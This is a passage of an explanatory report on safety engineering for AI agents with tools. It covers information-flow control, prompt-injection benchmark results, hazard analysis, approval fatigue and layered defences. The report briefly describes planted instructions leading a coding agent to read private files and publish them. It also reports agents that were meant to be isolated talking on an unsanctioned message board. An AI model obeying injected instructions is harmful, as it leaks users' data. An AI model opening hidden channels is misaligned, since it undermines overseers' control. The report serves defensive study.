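Microsoft writes in the documentation for its security system Fides that, for an agent without powerful tools, "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". The Meta incident shows that a wrong answer can still do harm if a person follows it, but that person at least has a chance to question it.

The general principle, which security engineers call least privilege, is that each program gets only the access its job requires. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article by the Fides team, advises designers to assume that a model's mistake or an attacker could trigger anything a user could ask the agent to do. The shop therefore has to block every way the agent could delete a server. Removing `delete_server` achieves little if the agent can also run commands on the servers as an administrator.

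If the shop needs deletions, it can replace `delete_server` with a tool that switches a server off and keeps its disk for 30 days. A wrong row would then cause an interruption instead of a permanent loss. This works only if the agent can't erase the disk early and someone notices the mistake within the 30 days. If a server prepares invoices every three months, its disk could be erased before anyone notices the server is off. Google's delayed quota cut went unnoticed in the same way.

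Some actions can't be made reversible. The shop can hold an outgoing email for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it, but once a customer has read a leaked address, nobody can undo the leak.

### Checking at the moment of action

A live check works best inside the tool that acts. If the agent checks traffic and then spends 40 seconds on other steps, staff could return the server to service in the meantime. The deletion tool can close this gap in four steps:

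1. It stops sending new customers to the server.
2. It measures the traffic that remains.
3. It confirms that a tested backup exists.
4. It deletes the server, or cancels and lets customers back in.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of separation between planning and action, so that a system can check, delay or block a bad decision before it takes effect. Step 3 protects the orders if the server is idle.

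### Restricting which data may reach which tool

Information-flow control limits which data may influence which command. In Microsoft's description, software first labels each piece of data, for example as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. It then passes the labels on, so that anything derived from several sources gets the strictest of their labels. Before each tool call, it compares the labels with a policy and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

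In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. A reply that draws on both therefore has the readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

and the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. The software doesn't have to recognise a sales figure, because it only compares lists of readers.

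### From hazard analysis to enforceable rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to work out what such rules should contain. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools: `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The example involves no attacker or false information. The user confirmed the new meeting time but was not asked about the email.

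Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value timely communication, so a late notice is a loss too. The analysts then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and decide which losses to address. This gives them two requirements, which they turn into specifications that software can check without a model's judgement:

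| Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|
| Emails about an event contain only essential details, and private information only with the user's permission | Event details are private to non-attendees, and anything derived from them is at least as private. An email must exclude data that are private to its recipient |
| The agent promptly tells all other attendees about a change | One email to every attendee must directly follow each `update_event` call |

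The privacy rule restricts the flow of data, while the notification rule restricts the order of calls. Software outside the agent would enforce both with four tiers. The last column applies them to the invented shop:

| Tier | Calendar agent | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private data may not reach `send_email` | A row based on a guess may not lead to `delete_server` |
| Require | Emails to attendees follow each change | A notice to staff follows each deletion |
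| Allow | The first notice to each attendee needs no approval | A restart after failed live checks needs no approval |
| Confirm | The user decides whether an email may include private information | The manager decides whether to delete a server that holds data |

The rules can themselves depend on shared information. If the attendee list still includes someone who has left the project, the notification rule requires an email to that person, and the privacy rule permits it because they are listed as an attendee.

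The software needs labels to apply the rules. Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that makes descriptions of a tool's behaviour optional. Doshi and colleagues propose mandatory labels for what a tool can do (such as read or write), whether data are confidential, and whether a tool's output is verified or untrusted. A label can also mark something as uncertain, such as whether an event title contains personal information, in which case the software asks the user. The shop could probably rely on labels from its own tools, but an outside supplier's labels might need certification.

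Doshi and colleagues checked the idea with a model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. The model contains the agent's steps, tools, messages and labels, and it defines a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set size for a leak. It quickly found one without the rules and found none with them. With the rules in place, it still found harmless sequences in which the agent created an event, moved it and emailed the participants, so the rules were not preventing leaks by blocking everything.

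This result holds only for the modelled tools, with correct labels and sequences within the size limit. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built software that intercepts a real agent's calls. They plan to build it and measure how the rules affect useful work and how many notifications users get.

### What the restrictions cost

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents measurements of Fides, working software that hides untrusted text from the main model. The main model sees only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool. It can also ask a second model, which has no tools, to extract something from the text.

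Fides was tested on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. The attacks were malicious instructions planted in data the agent would read, a technique called prompt injection. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The percentages are averages over the four areas, measured without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without policy checks | 152 | 84% |
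| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| Fides, without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| Fides, with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The checks stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed, and Fides recovered some of that loss. The agent completed fewer banking tasks because many of them require it to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and it is not allowed to make a payment after reading an untrusted file. Fides did better with a stronger model, completing 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1. Both models are old, so the checks may block fewer tasks with newer ones.

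Microsoft's experimental version of Fides for developers has a mode that tracks the labels without blocking anything. A company can use it to estimate in advance how blocking would affect its own agent.

### A trusted label doesn't make a fact true

A trusted label describes the source of the data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which describes a similar system, defines the label as a record of the sources that influenced the data, so an old row and a current one from the same source get the same label. Microsoft counts internal databases as trusted, and the GitHub tools in its prototype do the same for files from private repositories. Under these rules, an outdated row in the shop's own table could lead to a deletion, and so could an old internal wiki page like Amazon's.

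In one banking task, hiding data left the agent with incomplete information. The agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. Fides showed it the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions, which were untrusted. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description, although the payment could have been the rent. Costa and colleagues point out that this broke no policy, because the agent had used only trusted data.

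More informative labels could help. Doshi and colleagues plan to add provenance to theirs, and the shop could add the time of the last check. Anything derived from several rows would inherit the oldest check time among them, much as it inherits the strictest privacy label. A nightly summary would then show the age of the original observation instead of the age of the copy, and software could block any deletion that relies on an observation that is too old.

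Old tools may not supply such labels. *APPA* (2026), another design for information-flow control, marks missing labels as "Unknown" instead of assuming a level of trust. The shop could accept a row of unknown age when counting servers but reject it when deleting them.

### Asking a person

People can catch mistakes that labels miss. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up to Fides, that information-flow control doesn't prevent hallucinations or misreadings. They conclude that this control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not in general. The shop's manager may remember that server 7 holds the orders even if nobody wrote it down. In the Chinese ship case, people stopped the operation because they examined where the report came from.

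Approval becomes less effective when people see so many harmless requests that they start accepting them without reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the effect clear. Some reports had both problems. An example of an unclear prompt is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how often approval prompts prevented a failure.

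A high approval rate is hard to interpret. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines instead of growing trust. Some coding tools also let users approve a type of action for a whole session. If the manager correctly approved the deletion of server 3 and then allowed deletions for the rest of the session, the agent could delete server 7 without asking.

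One remedy is to ask a person less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The gate blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends only the rest to a person.

Labels can also reduce how often an agent asks a person for approval. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that agents needed for the AgentDojo tasks the agents completed. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average per run of the benchmark, and Fides needed 18.8. Their own agent, Prudentia, plans its steps to avoid breaking the rules. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while Fides needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every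 request, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who get fewer requests read them more carefully.

Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. If an email lists ten tasks, one approval covers all ten. This would be risky for the shop's status table, because the manager would accept every wrong row by approving the table once.

Better approval prompts would also help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line. A manager who sees `delete_server 7` can do little more than guess. A useful prompt would show who wrote the row and when they last checked it, the current traffic, the latest tested backup, and whether staff could undo the deletion. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action is recoverable and giving stronger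 warnings when it isn't. The prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describe the action without recommending approval, which is a sensible way to avoid steering the reviewer.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates change as reviewers tire, moving people between tasks, and choosing reviewers with the expertise to judge the agent's output. The shop could also measure attention directly by occasionally including a request to delete a test server that is plainly in use and counting how often the manager approves it.

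### Monitoring and recovery

Monitoring comes last because it usually detects harm that has already begun. It is still necessary because no single safeguard is reliable in the worst case, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents. They propose measuring, among other things, the rate of unsafe actions and the time it takes to contain a problem. Containment time matters especially for the shop, since an agent that has deleted one server because of a faulty table may delete the next within seconds.

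To recover from a wrong action, staff also have to correct the shared information. Jing and colleagues note that undoing a failure becomes much harder once it involves shared memory. If staff restore server 7 but leave the row unchanged, the agent may delete it again. Other agents may also have recorded that the server no longer exists, and staff must find and correct those notes too.

### The arithmetic of several layers

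Suppose that 1 in 100 deletion requests relies on a wrong row, that a live check misses 1 in 20 of these, and that a reviewer misses 1 in 5 of those that remain. These numbers are invented. If the check and the reviewer fail independently, the share of requests that end in a wrong deletion is

1/100 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1/10,000.

Of 10,000 requests, 100 rely on a wrong row. The check stops 95 of these and the reviewer stops four of the other five, so one wrong deletion goes ahead.

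Now suppose a programmer speeds up the check by having it read a cached copy of the status table, and the reviewer's screen shows the same copy. The copy shows "retired" in all 100 cases, so the check passes and the reviewer has no reason to object. All 100 deletions go ahead, and the rate returns to 1 in 100 even though the shop still has both layers.

This is a common-cause failure, in which several layers fail together because they depend on the same thing. Even occasional dependence does a lot of damage. If the check and the reviewer both fall back on the cached copy for 10% of requests, the rate is

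1/100 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/20 × 1/5) = 0.00109,

or about 11 wrong deletions in 10,000 requests instead of one.

Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from a shared cause that disables every layer at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of *n* similar layers fails with probability *q*, and *n* is at least two, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

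βq + ((1 − β)q)^n.

For layers that each miss 1 in 20 wrong requests, this gives:

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

With β at 10%, the fourth layer adds almost nothing, because the shared cause alone accounts for 0.5%. Halving β to 5% would reduce the figure for two layers to 0.48%, which is lower than the figure for four layers with the original β. Removing a shared dependency can therefore help more than adding another check.

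The model is crude because real layers differ and a shared cause may disable only some of them. The shop has no data to estimate β, but it can list what its layers share. They may read the same table, use the same model or run on the same network. It is particularly bad if the agent can delete the server and its backup with the same login, because one mistaken clean-up could remove both.

Making deletions recoverable reduces the severity of a wrong deletion, whereas adding another check reduces its probability. With independent layers, 1 in 10,000 requests still removes a server that the shop needs. But if staff can restore the server, the result is, say, a two-hour interruption instead of the permanent loss of the orders.

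If the shop lists permanent loss as a separate outcome, recovery does make that outcome rarer. Permanent loss would follow 1 in 500,000 requests if recovery failed 1 time in 50. The shop can count the benefit of recovery either way, but only once.

### A formula for the remaining risk

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate residual risk, the risk that remains with protections in place. The analyst describes a failure path, the route an error takes through a system. A path can run through seven layers: physical equipment, sensors, data, computing, actuators (parts that carry out actions), the environment and timing. At each layer, the error can take one of five forms: corruption, delay, omission, replay, or abuse of a connection between parts. Corruption, delay and omission roughly match false, stale and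 incomplete information.

The analyst then calculates a score for the path:

risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | How frequent the threat is |
| R | How easily it can reach the system |
| E | How feasible it is to exploit the weakness |
| S | How severe the final consequence is |
| A | How much the impact spreads along the way |
| K | How effective the protections are |

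K is the chance of a catastrophe within a set time without the protections, divided by the chance with them. Both chances come from a Markov model, in which the system moves at random between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. The protections change how quickly it moves between them. A separate penalty covers time the system spends in a degraded state that people can't readily observe.

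In the shop, the live check alone would give K = 20 and the reviewer alone K = 5. Multiplying these values gives K = 100, which is right if the two protections fail independently. If both read the cached table, K = 1. Karim and colleagues allow multiplication only when the protections' effects are roughly separable, and require analysts to model overlapping protections together.

They applied the formula to two invented cases:

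| Case | Chance of catastrophe without protections | With protections | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | About 77% | 50.6% | 1.527 | 2,563,283 |
| Banking agent | About 30% | 22.3% | 1.339 | 966,412 |

Karim and colleagues caution that the scores don't correspond to money or physical harm and are useful only for comparison. Both cases cover only 0.75 seconds. For the banking agent, this is too short for the penalty for poorly observed problems to have any real effect.

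Karim and colleagues tested the framework in simulations, not on real failures. They ran 5,000 simulations per case, and the average for the robot, 2,553,038, was close to the calculated score. This agreement shows that the calculation is consistent with its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are realistic. They leave calibration with data from working systems to future work.

Like the risk priority number, the formula can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score.

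K is the easiest input for a small team to measure. The shop could plant wrong rows in a test copy of its system, then compare how many wrong deletions go ahead with the protections on and off. It should test the live check and the reviewer together.

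## Do methods built for fixed functions extend to open-ended tool use?

Engineers who analyse a car with HARA start from a list of its functions, such as steering, braking and lighting. An agent has no comparable list. Its designers choose the tools, but the agent decides which to call, in what order and with what inputs, so it can do things that nobody specified before deployment.

Household robots that take instructions in everyday language pose the same problem. A factory robot has a fixed set of movements, but someone could ask a household robot to deliver hot soup while a child is playing. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that experts can't list by hand the risks of every possible task in every home.

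### How quickly the possibilities multiply

An agent that has *t* tools and makes *n* calls can combine them in *t*^*n* ways:

| Tools | Calls | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 243 |
| 3 | 10 | 59,049 |
| 30 | 5 | 24.3 million |
| 30 | 10 | About 6 × 10^14 |

A reviewer who checked one sequence per second would need about 19 million years for the last row.

These figures are only a rough guide. They overstate the work because most sequences are harmless, and many differ only in the order of two status checks. But they also leave out what each call acts on. If the invented shop has 20 servers, its agent's three tools allow 60 different calls, so there are about 778 million sequences of five calls instead of 243.

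The work grows much more slowly with STPA, because analysts examine commands instead of sequences. Thirty commands, at four questions each, would need only 120 answers. But the answers depend on the context. Deleting a server may be safe or harmful depending on facts such as whether it is in use and whether a backup exists. Ten such yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, and answering all 120 questions for each would take 122,880 answers. Analysts avoid this by grouping contexts. For example, "the agent deletes a server that is in use" covers half of the combinations at once. This works only if the analysts know which facts matter, which they may not for an agent with many uses.

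A tool that runs arbitrary code is even harder to analyze. Suppose the shop adds `run_command`, which executes any program on a server. This adds only four questions to the analysis, but the agent could use the command to delete the orders, email the customer list or rewrite the status table. An analyst could never list every situation in which running it causes harm.

Tool calls that are harmless on their own can also do harm together. Doshi and colleagues mention a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing changes are both normal work for a coding agent.

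### A standard for systems that work as designed

Carmakers already have a standard, ISO 21448 (2022), for harm that occurs without a malfunction. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from shortfalls in a system's specification or abilities. The middle column gives the examples that Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) use in *STEAM & MoSAFE* to explain the standard's main terms, and the last column applies those terms to the shop.

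| Term | In a car | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient specification | Engineers specified too little braking for some situation | The instructions say to delete retired servers, but not what to do if one holds data |
| Insufficient performance | The object detector misses too many obstacles | The model confuses two servers named in the same row |
| Triggering condition | Bad weather, or an obstacle that looks unusual | Someone re-saved an old row today |

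A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns a weakness into dangerous behaviour. The idea suits stale information well, because an agent may handle hundreds of rows correctly and then mishandle one with a misleading date.

The standard sets out a process that engineers repeat until the risk is acceptable:

1. They specify the system and the conditions it is meant to work in.
2. They identify hazards, rate them and decide how much risk is acceptable.
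3. They look for weaknesses and triggering conditions, and estimate how likely the resulting hazards are.
4. They test the scenarios they know to be unsafe.
5. They explore further to find unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of.
6. They evaluate the remaining risk and, if it is acceptable, deploy the system.
7. They watch the system in use and feed any new problems back into the process.

A fixed list of functions lacks the fifth step. The shop could carry out this step by replaying old requests against altered copies of the status table, or by letting staff who didn't build the agent try to mislead it.

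The standard is harder to apply to agents than to cars because a single error by an agent can be enough to cause harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a single error is often harmless in a car. If the detector misses an obstacle for a moment, the car can brake harder a moment later, and only a longer series of misses causes a crash. An agent that deletes a server because of one wrong row can't make up for the error a moment later, so an acceptable error rate for a car's detector may be far too high for the shop.

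### Can anyone write a complete enough specification?

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that ISO 21448 presumes engineers can write a sufficiently complete specification before deployment. The incidents they list show how hard this is for robotaxis (driverless taxis). One robotaxi followed a bus with a pivot in the middle, tracked only the front half and crashed into the back half. Another drove into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. A concert overloaded the mobile phone network and left several robotaxis stranded on a street unrelated to the event.

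In the most serious case, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked but struck them too. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath it. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, but here the car was acting on incomplete information. The company tried to portray this as a freak event nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen consider it highly problematic for a car to move before it has located someone it has just hit.

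The standard's last step does provide for problems that appear only after deployment. Whether this is enough depends on how much harm the first occurrence does. A company can learn from a car stuck in concrete with little harm, but losing its orders would be too harmful a way for the shop to learn about a missing rule.

The objection is stronger for agents than for cars. Engineers can at least describe a car's surroundings in terms of roads, weather and speed, but an agent may receive any request and read any text.

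Koopman and Widen also ask who keeps a system within the conditions it was designed for. A pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather, but a system without a human operator has to enforce its own limits. It should refuse to start a job outside those limits, and it needs a safe response if conditions change suddenly. The shop could allow deletions only while staff are on duty and the traffic meter is working, with software outside the agent enforcing both conditions.

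Stopping is not always safe. A robotaxi that stops because it can't handle a situation may block an ambulance or fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. An agent that halts while moving customers between servers could leave them without a working one. The shop therefore has to specify a safe stopping point for each kind of job, as well as the conditions for stopping.

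### Narrowing the agent to one task

Doshi and colleagues recommend single-task agents instead of open-ended ones, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. They accept that single-task agents will be less useful and less independent, and they think some high-stakes work may be unsuitable for any agent.

Limiting an agent to fewer tools makes an exhaustive search more practical. With three tools, there are 88,572 sequences of up to ten calls, which a computer can check quickly if it has a model of what each call does. With thirty tools, a computer could still check all 25 million sequences of up to five calls, but there are 6 × 10^14 sequences of up to ten calls, which is too many to check.

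Designers face hard choices even with a narrow agent. For their calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues describe several ways to keep private appointments out of emails. The strictest forbids the agent from sending any email after it lists the calendar's events. This would also block most useful emails, because the agent has to read the calendar to find a conflict. A looser rule hides unrelated events before the agent writes the email. Developers who accept more risk could allow emails that follow an approved template, or require confirmation only for recipients outside the company.

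An agent with few tools can still have many effects. With `send_email`, it can write anything to anyone, including a request that a colleague delete server 7. The Meta incident began similarly, with a post that an employee acted on.

Narrowing what an agent does also does not correct wrong information. If a company divides a broad job among several narrow agents, the agents have to pass more information to one another, so more of it can become stale or incomplete. Narrowing is still worthwhile when the job allows it, mainly because analysts can then examine the agent thoroughly.

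### Building a system around an unreliable agent

Another response is to assume that the agent will sometimes do the wrong thing and to design the rest of the system accordingly. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* that engineers can check a deterministic agent by examining what it does in every state, but cannot do this with a generative model. A small change in the model's input can cause a large change in its behaviour.

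This contrast is slightly overstated, because ordinary software may also have too many states to examine one by one. But engineers can read a program's code and sometimes prove that it never does a certain thing, which they can't do with a large language model.

Bellay and colleagues take their approach from industries that depend on people, where safety specialists treat human error as unavoidable but manageable. These specialists change the system as well as training the person. Many human weaknesses have a counterpart in agents. An agent may have outdated reference material, much as a person may lack knowledge. An agent with more text than it can process loses track of instructions, as a tired person does. The counterpart of stress is conditions that change faster than the model can respond.

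Methods that rely on one person catching another's mistake may work less well with agents, because copies of a model tend to repeat one another's mistakes.

Some of the proposed controls restrict what passes between the agent and the rest of the system. For example, the agent might have to issue its commands in a small formal language that other software can check. Other controls use a model to supervise a model, such as a second agent that criticises the plan, or a step in which the agent considers the possible consequences of its actions. Bellay and colleagues propose these ideas as directions for research and report no experiments.

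This approach avoids the counting problem because a designer can guard a few effects instead of examining every sequence. The shop could list the effects that it can't undo, such as erasing a disk, sending a message outside the company, spending money or giving someone access to data. Every sequence that erases a disk has to use the storage system's erase function, so one check there covers them all. This works even for `run_command`, if the programs it runs can't bypass the check with an administrator's login.

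The designers still have to find every route to the effect, and the check needs reliable information of its own.

### Analysing the whole system

STPA can help find those routes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends applying it to the system in which a model works, including the people, monitoring software and emergency procedures. Analysts don't have to explain what happens inside the model, or assume in advance how a component might fail.

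This approach suits an agent with many tools because analysts can define an unsafe command by its effect. For example, the definition "the agent erases the only copy of data that the shop needs" covers `delete_server`, `run_command` and any tool the shop adds later, though analysts must still check whether each new tool can have that effect.

Even a team that studies only its worst loss needs a detailed diagram of commands and feedback before it can tell which commands might cause that loss. The effort must also be in proportion to the danger. A full analysis is easy to justify for an agent that can erase customer data, but not for one that only drafts internal newsletters.

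The 2025 paper recommends STPA as an addition to a company's existing safety work or a check on it, and accepts that other systematic approaches might find the same causes. It suggests a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare their findings with those of the company's current methods, and record the cost. Such pilots would supply some of the comparative evidence that STPA lacks.

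The main weakness for open-ended agents is that analysts draw the diagram before they know everything the agents will do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that were meant to be isolated communicated on a message board their operators had not sanctioned. That channel would be missing from any diagram drawn beforehand.

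A company can look for missing channels by comparing its logs with the diagram. If the logs show that two agents exchanged data but the diagram has no arrow between them, the team should add one and redo that part of the analysis. The logs may be incomplete, so it is safer to block every connection not in the diagram. Even then, two agents that can both write to an approved shared folder can use it to pass messages that nobody intended.

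### Generating hazards for each instruction

Instead of listing all hazards in advance, a system could look for them whenever it receives an instruction. ARGOS, the method that Chen and colleagues propose for household robots, does this in four steps:

1. Software picks out the important parts of the instruction, such as "child" and "delivery".
2. It looks up each part in a rule base prepared by experts. A child is unpredictable and can move sideways quickly, for example, and a delivery has to stay steady.
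3. A language model combines up to three of these factors and describes how they could lead to harm.
4. The model writes a safety requirement for each hazard, taking into account the relevant standards and the robot's physical limits.

In the soup example, a child runs in front of the robot. The robot makes an emergency stop, and the hot soup spills and scalds the child. An analyst who examined stopping and carrying separately might find nothing wrong with either. ARGOS proposed a limit on how hard the robot may brake while it carries something hot. Gentler braking makes a spill less likely, but it makes the robot more likely to hit the child. Someone has to decide which danger matters more, or require the robot to drive more slowly when it carries soup.

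Chen and colleagues started with 48 scenarios, which ARGOS expanded into 365 hazards. They compared ARGOS with a plain language model and with one instructed to reason step by step about the physical situation. Gemini 3 Pro scored the results from 1 to 10. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the underlying model, ARGOS scored 8.21 for revealing rare risks, against 6.73 for the plain model and 6.57 for step-by-step reasoning.

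Three people with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems then scored a sample of 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives their average scores, with Gemini's scores for the same sample in brackets:

| Criterion | Plain model | Step-by-step reasoning | ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically realistic | 6.97 (8.88) | 7.34 (8.84) | 7.94 (9.46) |
| Reveals rare risks | 6.43 (6.24) | 5.29 (6.66) | 7.26 (8.56) |
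| Useful for writing requirements | 6.49 (7.21) | 5.46 (7.45) | 7.34 (8.91) |

Both the human judges and Gemini ranked ARGOS first on every criterion, but Gemini usually gave higher scores, by about 1.5 points for ARGOS. For rare risks, Gemini also ranked step-by-step reasoning above the plain model, while the people ranked it well below. A team that relied only on Gemini's scores would have chosen the weaker of these two methods. The people found the step-by-step output repetitive and called some of it "Correct Nonsense". In one case about carrying hot water, it described the risk of slipping six times.

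Much of ARGOS's success probably comes from its expert-written rule base. In one scenario, a robot handles a rose near a balloon. A version without the rule base limited only the robot's speed, while ARGOS retrieved the fact that roses have thorns and limited the force of its grip. Neither of the two comparison methods had the rule base, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from combining factors and how much came from the experts' rules.

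A second test supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues scored the safety requirements with parts of ARGOS removed. The full method scored 7.97. Removing the safety standards lowered the score only to 7.85, but removing the experts' properties while keeping the standards lowered it to 7.28, slightly below the plain model's 7.38.

ARGOS therefore replaces a list of functions with a list of properties. This is an improvement, because a few hundred properties can describe a huge number of tasks. But it may still miss a danger if the experts left out the relevant property, or if the harm requires four factors. The scores don't show how often this happens, because they measure only the quality of the hazards ARGOS found. Chen and colleagues intend ARGOS to help experts, not replace them.

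The shop could build a similar rule base for software, which would record that a server may hold the only copy of something, a table row may be old, and a sale brings more traffic. If the manager asks the agent to remove idle servers before Friday's sale, combining the request with the recorded properties of servers and sales would show that a server idle today may be essential on Friday.

An analysis of the instruction alone cannot catch a wrong row that the agent reads later. The shop would have to repeat the analysis just before each severe command, including everything the agent has read by then. The delay is small compared with the harm that an irreversible deletion could cause.

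### Can a model do the analysis?

Because nobody can analyse every instruction by hand, this approach depends on models that can recognise and rate hazards. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 3,000 real HARA cases from the car industry. In every case the car produces drive force that nobody asked for, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby vary. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described the hazard and then rated its severity, exposure and controllability. A fixed table converted these ratings into the ASIL, the overall safety level.

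Most of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for explaining how the malfunction leads to the accident was only 0.200. The explanations often left out details such as a slope or the distance to the next car. Wu and colleagues consider the models useful for exploring hazards and preparing documents, but the low score suggests that even the descriptions need careful review.

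The safety levels were worse. Wu and colleagues measured them with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed cases and false alarms and weights rare and common levels equally. The best model scored 0.261. A set of fixed rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. For controllability alone, the rules scored higher than 13 of the 18, although they were based only on whether the car had a driver and whether the other road user was within a safe distance.

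In one case, a car was slowing down at 40 km/h when someone crossed the road 33 metres ahead. The experts judged that a driver could easily avoid an accident (C1), which gave ASIL B. The model rated the situation hard to control (C3), which gave ASIL D, the strictest level. Overrating this hazard would have wasted effort, but underrating a hazard is more dangerous. With three worked examples in the prompt, the models wrongly classified 14.9% of the hazards that needed a safety level as needing none. With an added instruction to reason step by step, this rose to 41.0%.

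A single accuracy figure can hide how often a model dismisses severe hazards. Step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of one Qwen3.5 model from 23.7% to 53.3%, but cases that need no safety level are common in the data, so a model can raise its accuracy by choosing that answer more often. Anyone who uses a model to rank an agent's hazards should therefore check separately how many severe ones it dismisses.

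Automated HAZOP studies have a similar weakness. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models a diagram of pipes and instruments and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' text, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Most of their recommendations were procedures for people to follow, with little variety in other kinds of protection. A worksheet cost as little as about one cent, so the main expense is experts' time spent reviewing the results. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may produce fewer invalid scenarios.

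Some evidence is more favourable. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a human expert judged the unsafe commands and loss scenarios that a model identified to be mostly correct and useful. The model received the context of an existing analysis and filled in particular steps, which is easier than carrying out a whole study alone.

The choice of model also affects how much an analysis covers. When Tetteh and colleagues ran their STPA tool on three devices with models from five companies, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per device and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A longer list is not necessarily better, but a team that used only GPT-4o would not know that another model could list four times as many.

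Applying the tool to its own design also revealed hazards in the analysis process. For example, someone could steer the results by altering the system description, or send out a report that still contained errors. The first hazard is another case of false shared information, because the model would base its analysis of the shop on a wrong description.

The tool's fixed slots don't guarantee that a model's analysis covers every type of unsafe command. When one model's answers broke off in eight slots, the tool recorded them as "not applicable". It also logged that the answers had broken off, but a hurried reader could take those entries to mean that no danger existed. Tetteh and colleagues also report that a longer list of principles in the prompt initially seemed to lead the tool to find more hazards in itself, but this result disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled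 settings.

Models can therefore suggest hazards for a person to review, and using several different models will probably widen the search. The evidence doesn't support letting a model decide that a hazard is too minor to examine.

### What tests can add

Tests can reveal behaviour that nobody predicted. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) expanded 112 expert-written scenarios into 1,072 and ran them on 12 agents with simulated tools. On average, the judges rated 47.1% of all runs as unsafe, and over 60% of runs in scenarios with misleading context.

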